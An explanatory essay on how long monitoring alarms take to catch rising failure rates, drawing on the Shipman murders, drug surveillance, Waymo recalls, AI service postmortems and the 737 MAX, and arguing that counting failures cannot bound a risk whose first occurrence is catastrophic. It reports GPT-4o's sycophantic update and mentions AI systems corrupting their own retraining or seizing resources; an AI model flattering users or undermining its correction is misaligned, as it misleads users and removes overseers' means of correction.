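Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who killed patients for more than two decades. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and classed 45 more as probable. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports a retrospective calculation that a risk-adjusted CUSUM of his patients' deaths would have signalled at the end of 1985, when he had killed 64 of the confirmed victims. The police arrested him in 1998, nearly 13 years later.

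By that reckoning, 64 confirmed killings happened before there was enough evidence. The other 151, or 70% of the confirmed total, happened during the response lag, at about twelve a year.

The chart counts all deaths, so the 64 killings are excess failures. The formula for N gives only ten for a doubling with a threshold of 4. A steady rise of about 13% would give 64, but Shipman did not kill at a steady pace. Spiegelhalter and Best describe phases of increased activity, especially after he began to practise alone in 1992. They do not give the normal number of deaths among his patients, so the actual increase ratio is unknown.

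The 1985 alarm is hypothetical, because nobody compiled death rates for individual family doctors, although the death certificates needed to do so existed. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, compared the certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local doctors. He estimated an excess of 175 deaths among women and 49 among men aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group that the inquiry confirmed a year later.

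A real monitor would also have had to cover all the other family doctors in England and Wales, which had at least 27,000 in total. Keeping false alarms across all of them as rare as for one doctor would add about 10 to the chart's threshold. If Shipman had doubled his patients' death rate, the chart with this higher threshold would have needed about 26 more killings to signal. It would have signalled after about 90, when well over half of his confirmed victims were still alive.

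The inquiry commissioned a pilot study from Imperial College London to test whether such monitoring was feasible. The researchers charted 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999 with a threshold of 3, and the charts signalled for 12 of them, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the charts had signalled for the same share of all 27,000 doctors, investigators would have had to look into about 320 cases over seven years, or 46 a year.

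Annual death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages. A chart with the same baseline for every doctor would flag one with many frail patients as a possible murderer. The researchers allowed for this variation in their charts, which reduces false alarms but makes a real killer harder to detect. Spiegelhalter and Best consider such charts feasible as a screening tool, provided a cautious investigation follows each signal.

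### Drug harms in insurance records

In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues tested how long a statistical monitor takes to detect known side effects. They replayed historical data from nine American health plans through the same type of test that the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses. They examined five pairs of a drug and a side effect with a known link, and two pairs without one as controls. The side effects included heart attacks and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue.

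The test detected four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after the simulated surveillance began. The number of events expected by the time of detection varied substantially, so these times don't correspond to one typical number of patients harmed. Kulldorff and Silva calculated that detecting a doubled risk takes about 19 events on average. The health plans would reach that number in 13 months with about one and a half events a month, or in 39 months with about one every two months.

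The delay of 13 to 39 months is only the time it took for enough evidence to accumulate to produce a statistical signal. The data were already complete, and nobody had to confirm a signal or decide whether to withdraw a drug. In live use, those steps would add to the delay.

Most of the harm would occur outside the plans, as with any small sample. If the plans covered 3% of the people who take a drug, 19 cases among their members would mean about 630 nationwide.

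The test raised no false signals for the two controls, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a test with a 5% chance of a false signal for each control would raise none about 90% of the time. The fifth known harm never produced a signal, so the data put no upper limit on the harm that drug could cause before an alarm.

### Waymo robotaxis and school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its warning signals on. An interaction here is an encounter with such a bus, and a failure is an illegal pass. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents.

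Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

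| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known failure from this fault |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in illegal passes and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
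| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board opens its own investigation |
| 25 March | Another illegal pass in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's field monitoring detected the failure of 22 September, but the company connected it to the fault only later. On the same day, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and a media report of it prompted the federal investigation. NHTSA had one incident on file when it opened the investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

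The Austin school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, but no driver had reported a Waymo. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found the violations when the Atlanta incident led it to review its footage. It counted 19 from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November.

Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. In their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), they reported an average of 1.5 violations a week and complained that five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that a software update was in place. In one of the 19 incidents, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

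Those five violations do not show that the new software failed, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version. Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations happened no later than 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of when there was enough evidence to act. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them, so the baseline there could have been about one every two weeks. If all 12 linked citations came from Austin, the fault roughly quadrupled that rate. A CUSUM tuned to that increase, with a threshold of 4, would need about six violations to raise an alarm, and Austin would have reached that number by mid-October.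 About ten more violations followed before Waymo had updated every car.

The violations continued after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January, five more in roughly six school weeks. At the earlier rate, about nine would be expected in that time, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in eight. The drop is consistent with Waymo's statement that the update improved its performance, but it is too small to confirm it. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, and two or three of the violations happened after that.

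At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the software's judgement about blocking buses would not have prevented this violation, and a chart that only counts illegal passes does not distinguish between the two causes.

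The total is still secret because NHTSA marked its counts as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. NHTSA did state in its November 2026 filing that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. If the confidential counts include Austin's 19, at least 20 more incidents followed the fix. The review is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

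### Should Waymo have stopped during school hours?

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, just over eight hours each school day. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to stop operating during those hours. When it announced the recall in December, it argued that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

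Stopping would probably have prevented the five violations between then and mid-January. Whether it would have made children safer depends on who would have driven instead. Waymo's chief safety officer says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars safely encounter thousands of school buses each week and perform better than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they perform perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

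Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week was therefore about 0.8% of the total. Its cars did worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and more than ten times worse if they made up less than about 0.08%. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing number, which is how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

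### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo acted faster on two other faults in 2026. In the larger case, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the cars could respond better to closures.

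On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to the freeways on 25 June. The repair took about four weeks to reach the first cars, but cars that stayed off the freeways could not enter construction zones there.

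Thirteen failures therefore came before the second restriction, as did an unspecified number of "other events" that the committee also considered. The seven failures in May came after the first response, which had dealt with planned closures but not the cars' general difficulty in recognising construction zones.

Twelve of the 13 failures happened on two days. The formula for N assumes independent failures, but cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake. Even if a monitor had fired at the second failure, on 19 April, staff would have needed to act within hours to prevent any of the other four that day.

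A chart designed to detect a rising failure rate might never have fired. The recall covers the software from March 2022 onwards, so the weakness was probably part of the baseline. The only change may have been how often the cars encountered construction zones.

The other fault concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its operations the same day. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water on 4 April. Waymo therefore acted after two publicly known failures, 16 days after the first.

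### Faults in AI services

AI companies report the dates of their faults more readily than the number of failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its model Claude give worse responses in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed its load increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. If traffic was constant, that hour affected as many requests as 20 hours at the original rate.

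Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it on its own platform on 16 September. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic did not publish the number of requests, so outsiders cannot work out how many failures there were.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. A hypothetical example shows why the wait could be so long. Suppose users normally rate 5% of responses as bad but would rate half of misrouted responses as bad. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the share of bad ratings to 5.36%, a relative increase of only 7%.

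If the service handles a million requests a day and users rate 1,000 of them, a chart tuned to detect that increase and set to give about one false alarm a year takes around three weeks to fire. By then, about 170,000 requests have been misrouted. If users rated every request, a chart with the same false-alarm rate would fire in about two hours, after about 600 misrouted requests. Once the misrouted share reached 16%, even the chart with 1,000 ratings a day would fire in less than a day.

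Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the load change. Two more faults had begun on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the model overlook the most probable next word. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

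The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on live systems. In spring 2026 it was again slow to trace complaints to their causes, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. Three changes had made Claude Code worse:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
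| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much faster responses. Users complained soon after the release. The company tried making the setting easier to find, then restored the old default. It spent most of those 34 days deciding whether the change was a mistake, which no alarm could have determined.

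The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week of the 15 days. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction immediately. The company did not report what share of traffic any of the three changes affected.

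OpenAI withdrew a faulty update more quickly in April 2025. The new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) dates the release to 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not estimate how many conversations were affected.

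Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. A chart of users' thumbs-down ratings might not have detected it either, since people may rate a flattering answer highly.

### Waiting for evidence and waiting for action

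| Case | When the rate rose | Failures when the evidence sufficed | Failures by the time of action | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipman | in phases from the 1970s | 64 killings | 215 killings | nobody compiled death rates by doctor |
| Known drug harms | when patients began taking the drug | varied, after 13 to 39 months | none to count, as the data were historical | no response to measure |
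| Waymo, school buses | mid-September 2025 | about 6 in Austin (estimate) | about 16 in Austin by the end of the update (estimate) | diagnosis, repair and gradual installation |
| Waymo, construction zones | no known rise | between 1 and 6 | at least 13 | the first response was too narrow |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | not published | not published, fix after 30 days | unclear complaints with several causes |
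| Claude Code | March and April 2026 | not published | not published, fixes after 4 to 34 days | a disputed trade-off and a bug that was hard to reproduce |
| GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | not published | not published, first correction after 3 days | tests that did not measure flattery |

The response lag accounted for most of the harm in the Shipman and school bus cases, and probably in the construction zones, where at least seven of the 13 failures came after the company had responded once. A better statistical test would have changed little in these cases. Reducing the harm required someone to collect the death certificates, watch the bus footage or keep the cars off the freeway for longer.

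In the drug study, the whole delay was, by design, time spent waiting for enough statistical evidence. The same kind of wait may also explain most of the first three weeks of Claude's misrouting, when the fault was small and few users reported it. From 29 August the evidence was much stronger, and the six days until the fix were mainly a delay in responding. Those six days may have contained more failures than the preceding weeks, because the misrouted share was up to 20 times higher.

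In the Claude Code case, deciding and diagnosing took longer than noticing that users were unhappy. For GPT-4o, OpenAI spent about two days gathering evidence after the full release and about two more removing the update, so neither stage clearly took longer.

### Which failures people notice

All of these cases except the drug study are on record because somebody noticed the failures, which makes them a biased sample. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The difference between nine and 24 is weak evidence of where the cars drove worse. Atlanta's count also starts before the August software, so it may include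 failures with an older cause.

The bias can make delays look longer or shorter than they usually are. Operators seldom publish a postmortem when they catch a fault within minutes, so the public record contains too many slow responses. But the record also omits faults that nobody ever notices, whose delays never end. For example, the monitoring in the Imperial College pilot would almost certainly not have flagged a doctor who had killed three patients.

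Comparing the failures found by two independent methods can give an estimate of how many both missed. If Waymo's own monitoring had picked up half of the violations that Austin's cameras recorded, for example, it would probably also miss about half in cities without cameras, and the true number there would be about twice what Waymo knew of. The estimate fails if both methods overlook the same kinds of incident. The comparison requires knowing how Waymo learned of each incident, which NHTSA asked in its information request.

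Brown and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing the harms before they ran the test, so that a miss would count as much as a detection. The test missed one of five known harms, and a 20% miss rate based on so few cases is very uncertain. The rate also applies only to side effects that doctors had discovered by other means.

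## Why can monitoring not bound a risk whose first occurrence is catastrophic?

An alarm that counts failures cannot fire before the first failure, however low its threshold. This is tolerable for misrouted requests or wrong answers from a chatbot, because the operator can accept a few and design the alarm to stop the rest. When the first failure is catastrophic, it causes more loss than the operator can accept or recover from before the alarm can fire.

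### The argument and its proof

The argument makes three assumptions:

- The alarm responds only to the catastrophic event itself, and not to anything that happens before it.
- One event already causes more loss than anyone could accept.
- Nothing can intervene between the event and the harm.

If two copies of a service have the same users, requests and random outcomes, but only one has a monitor, they behave identically until the first catastrophic event. Before that event, the monitor records only uneventful interactions, so its alarm stays silent and the operator changes nothing. The event therefore occurs at the same interaction in both copies. By then it is too late to prevent the harm, so both suffer the same unacceptable loss.

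This holds for every possible sequence of requests and outcomes, so the chance of at least one event in a given period is the same with and without the monitor. If each interaction independently has a chance c of causing the event, then over n interactions

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−cn)

This formula does not include the threshold, the false-alarm interval or the response lag. It assumes a constant c and independent interactions, but the comparison of the two copies holds without either assumption. Even if a software update made the event ten times as likely overnight, the first event would still occur in both copies at the same moment.

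An operator could also use a rule that stops the service even if no event has occurred, for example after 100 billion interactions. This would reduce the risk by reducing n. But every uneventful record is the same, so the rule would always stop the service at the same point, and the operator could have set that limit before launch without a monitor.

Suppose that c, the chance that a single interaction causes a catastrophe, is 1 in a trillion and the service handles a billion interactions a day. In a year it handles 365 billion, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 31%, even if the alarm is perfect and shuts the service down instantly. To reduce that chance to 1% a year, the operator would have to make catastrophes about 36 times rarer per interaction or cut traffic to about 28 million interactions a day.

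### Second and later events

A monitor can still prevent repeat catastrophes. The table compares two services that each handle a billion interactions a day, one that keeps running after a catastrophe and one that shuts down permanently after the first.

| Chance of the event per interaction | Chance of at least one event in a year, monitored or not | Expected events in a year, no monitor | Expected events in a year, with shutdown | Reduction |
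|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 97% | 3.65 | 0.97 | 73% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 31% | 0.365 | 0.306 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 3.6% | 0.0365 | 0.0358 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.36% | 0.00365 | 0.00364 | 0.2% |

The monitor helps less when the event is rarer, because a second event in the same year was already unlikely. When cn is small, the reduction is about half of cn.

The monitor matters more if the victims could survive one event but not two. With c at 1 in a trillion, an unmonitored service has about a 5% chance of two or more events in a year. An instant shutdown after the first event reduces this to zero. If the operator takes 130 days to act, there is about a 12% chance of a second event in that time.

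### The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software called MCAS pushed its nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft three days after the second.

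An alarm that counted crashes could not have prevented the first one, though it could have prevented the second because evidence was available by then. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found that MCAS became the main suspect almost immediately after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to recover from a dive like Lion Air's, although, as FlightGlobal points out, the order did not mention MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

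On 3 December the FAA projected that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly. It expected a fix by July 2019.

These totals cover decades, but the decision to keep flying depended on the risk in the months before the fix. The FAA's numbers imply roughly one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years, if 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years and 15.4 crash. The fleet had reached 387 aircraft by the second crash, and that many would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, so the implied chance of another crash before the fix was about 2.4%. The Canadian broadcaster CJME gives the period as 45 years, which would lower the chance to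 1.6%.

The second crash came 97 days after the estimate. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a crash in that time was only about 1%, so either the FAA was very unlucky or its estimate was too low. The record before December already gave reason to doubt the estimate. Regulators had certified the aircraft 19 months before the Lion Air crash, and about 240 were in service when it happened, so the fleet had flown at most 380 aircraft-years. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was no more than 4%. The estimate therefore depended on the November instructions making pilots much better at recovering.

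The assumption about crews had little evidence behind it. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance allows four seconds. Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA about this. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he chose a similar figure for a different analysis by asking several pilots, whose estimates varied hugely, and settling on 1 in 100. If one crew in ten had failed to respond correctly to MCAS, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 21% instead of 2.4%.

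Two days after the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis suggesting a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to the Reuters report *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The December estimate implies about 0.7% for the same fleet and period. One more crash had raised the estimated risk roughly fortyfold, which shows how little anyone can tell about a rate from a single event.

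Boeing and the FAA nevertheless maintained that they had followed the established process. The estimate could not have grounded the fleet automatically, because only the head of the FAA can make that decision, with wide discretion (National Academies, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*, 2022). Boeing also delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the crashes, so traffic grew by more than half during the response lag. By February 2019, the company and the FAA had agreed to complete the software by 12 April (FlyerTalk, *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*). The second crash came a month before that date. Grounding the fleet in November would have prevented that crash, whatever the true risk was.

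### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

A harm is catastrophic if it is too large to accept, and irreversible if nobody can undo it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) separates these by classifying risks according to how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He calls a risk "terminal" if it would destroy or permanently cripple its victims. A death is terminal for the person who dies, but a hospital or a country can endure it.

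An alarm can therefore limit the number of small irreversible harms, because whether a failure can be undone does not affect how many occur before the alarm. The heart surgeons could not bring back a patient, but a CUSUM could limit how many more died before someone investigated.

A harm can be very large and still reversible. If a software fault stopped card payments across a country, the loss would grow by the hour, and an alarm in the first minute could prevent most of it. The argument that monitoring cannot bound a catastrophic risk assumes that nothing can intervene between the event and the harm, which is false in this case.

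When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who has a copy can run it. Even if an alarm later correctly detects that people are using the model to cause harm, the developer cannot recall the copies or restrict their use.

If a developer publishes a model and cannot recall the copies, the response lag in the formula for total failures has no end. Suppose the copies cause two failures a day. An alarm that needs 21 failures fires on the eleventh day, and another 730 failures follow in the next year. No single failure has to be catastrophic, because the irreversible step was publishing the model, which the developer did before it had any failures to count.

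The failures may eventually decline if people repair the software that a published model helps to attack, or switch to a newer model, but the developer controls neither. Bostrom describes a similar problem with research results. Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created one that killed all the unvaccinated animals, and soon published the work. Bostrom doubts that anyone could contain such information, however dangerous it was.

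### The value of waiting

If a step is irreversible, waiting may be worth more than the benefits it postpones. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed this for a wilderness that could not be restored once developers had built on it. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even if people are not averse to risk.

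Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publishing brings a benefit of 100 if the model is harmless and a loss of 300 if it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. Waiting reduces the benefit to 90.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the answer, publish only if harmless | 90 | 0 | 72 |
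| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 90 | −300 | 12 |

Publishing now looks worthwhile on its own, with an average gain of 20. Waiting is much better if the year reveals whether the model is harmful. That information is worth 60, the difference between waiting with it and waiting without it.

The developer could get some of that information by running the model on its own servers for the year. Monitoring during this wait works well if misuse is frequent and each case does little harm, because an alarm can then detect the misuse while the developer can still withdraw the model.

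The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn by delaying. A risk whose first occurrence is catastrophic may meet only the first two. If only use could reveal the danger, the developer learns nothing from a year without use, and waiting yields 12 instead of 20. A year of limited use does produce a record, but an alarm that responds only to the catastrophe will most likely not fire in that time, and a record without alarms is weak evidence about very rare events.

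The developer then has to choose between publishing now and never publishing. Publishing still has a positive average payoff if the loss is 300, but if the loss is 10,000, the average is −1,920 and no later alarm can improve it. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delay only if evidence can come from another source in the meantime, such as laboratory tests or better theory.

### Where trial and error works

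Bostrom applies similar reasoning to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even wars through repeated experience. With an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He concludes that people have to anticipate such threats and pay for prevention before anything has happened.

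Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk given what people knew then. Detecting a burning atmosphere from the test site would not have made the explosion any safer. Only work done before the test, such as calculation, could reduce the uncertainty.

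The argument about monitoring also applies to risks that do not threaten humanity. If a single accident would bankrupt a company, the first occurrence is catastrophic for that company, even though the rest of the world would recover.

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described mathematically when learning from mistakes works. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. He writes ρ for the most damage a single decision can do, and k for the latency, which is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take an outcome into account. This k is unrelated to the increase ratio. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it.

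In his low-stakes setting, the aim is to keep the system's total loss after T decisions within about ρk√T of a well-aligned system's. If a decision can cost at most $100 and the latency is ten decisions, ρk is $1,000. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is then $1 million after a million decisions, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The limit per decision shrinks because √T grows more slowly than T, as in Singh's result for monitors that average over several rates.

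If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is the whole amount at stake. The limit on accumulated harm then exceeds that amount from the first decision, so it gives no protection. The latency can be shortened only to one decision, because an alarm needs at least one failure to fire.

Christiano's condition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own retraining or seize resources from people, since either would remove the means of correction. He does not regard low stakes as sufficient for safety, because things could still deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that each look harmless to people who do not understand what the systems are doing. Monitoring would then miss these failures even though there were many of them.

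### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding safety in advance often makes people less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that early models of any technology are unreliable and improve because people use them, make mistakes and correct them. A rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety, he wrote, would stop almost everything new, and would have stopped the steam engine. He added that doing nothing also has risks, because it leaves in place dangers that a new technology could have reduced.

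He developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Its central contrast is between anticipation (preventing dangers beforehand) and resilience (recovering from them and learning). According to Reason's review of the book, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a decentralised society lets very many people try unfamiliar things on a small scale. Some of them are harmed, and everyone else learns from it.

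Wildavsky's theory works well for small, separate errors. A boiler explosion could kill the people nearby, but the industry survived it and engineers could build the next boiler differently. Wildavsky mocked the refusal of risk by comparing it to a line from a gangster film, "your first mistake will be your last." That line is literally true of a risk whose first occurrence leaves nobody able to try again, and he offers no way to learn from such a mistake.

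He did not claim to have one. In his 1979 letter, he accepted guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thinks resilience is usually better. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how many risks society should try to prevent.

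Wildavsky points out that possible harms vastly outnumber those that have happened, and that guarding against all of them would use up the resources people need to recover from the ones they failed to foresee. Anyone can describe a disaster and give it a small probability. The proof about the two copies shows only that a monitor will not reduce a first-occurrence risk if one exists. It does not establish that a particular system carries such a risk, or how large c is.

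His argument about the downsides of caution also still holds. In the example where c is 1 in a trillion, cutting traffic by 90% reduces the annual chance of a catastrophe from 31% to 3.6%, but it also removes 90% of the service's benefits. If the service diagnoses diseases, many people could die as a result. Whether to run it depends on those benefits, on c and on the size of the loss. A good alarm affects that decision only because it could prevent events after the first.

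Wildavsky's preference for variety suggests a more practical response, which is to limit how much one failure can affect. He would have limited nuclear power for this reason if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. Suppose 100 independent systems each serve a hundredth of the users. With the same c and the same total traffic, the chance of at least one event in a year is still 31%. But if an event disables only its own system, it affects a hundredth as many people, and the loss may become acceptable. An alarm could then protect the other 99 systems. Splitting a service does not help if one interaction can cause the full harm regardless of the number of users, as when someone obtains instructions for a biological weapon.

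*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) takes a position between Wildavsky and the advocates of strict prevention. Morone and Woodhouse accept that people usually solve complex problems by trial and error, but list several reasons why it may fail for environmental risks. Errors can affect billions of people, the damage may last for centuries, and the evidence can come too late. Persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to gather.

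They also noticed that the United States had so far avoided the catastrophes many people had predicted from nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering. They considered whether the country had been lucky or some of the harm had not yet appeared. But their case studies showed regulators limiting possible damage in advance, making cautious assumptions and testing for dangers instead of waiting for them to appear. These measures can reduce c or the size of the loss before the first event, which an alarm triggered by that event cannot do.

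### Recovery and insurance

Whether a loss is recoverable depends on who bears it. Boeing stayed in business after the two 737 MAX crashes, and the plane returned to service, but the passengers and their families could not recover. Many disasters that seem intolerable in advance do turn out to be survivable. If the people at risk can absorb one event, it is wrong to assume that one is too many, and an alarm can help prevent the next. However, the operator who chooses the alarm is often not the one who bears the loss.

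Insurance can make a financial loss bearable without making it less likely. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would cost $10 billion and the service would close after the first event. The insurer would expect to pay about $3.1 billion in the first year, so the premium would have to be at least that much. If c were 1 in 100 trillion, the expected payment would fall to about $36 million. A premium that reflects the risk therefore gives the operator a reason to reduce c before the first catastrophe, provided the insurer can estimate c.

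Insurers can usually pay large claims because they cover many customers whose losses are mostly unrelated. If thousands of companies depend on the same AI model, one fault could lead all of them to file claims at once, and the insurer might be unable to pay. In the most extreme case, nobody would be left to collect, which is why Bostrom notes that nobody could win a bet on human extinction.

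## Can lesser failures or blocked attempts give warning in time?

An alarm can fire before a catastrophe if the same fault also causes lesser failures, called precursors. For example, most cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus hit nobody, so an operator can count illegal passes and correct the software before a car hits a child. Operators can also check outputs before they take effect, so that some dangerous events end as blocked attempts. The argument that monitoring cannot bound a first-occurrence risk holds only if neither kind of warning is possible.

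### How many precursors an operator can afford

Let q be the catastrophic share, the fraction of failures that turn out catastrophic. Let F be the number of failures up to the correction, including those during the response lag. If every failure independently has the same chance q of being catastrophic, then

chance of a catastrophe before correction = 1 − (1 − q)^F

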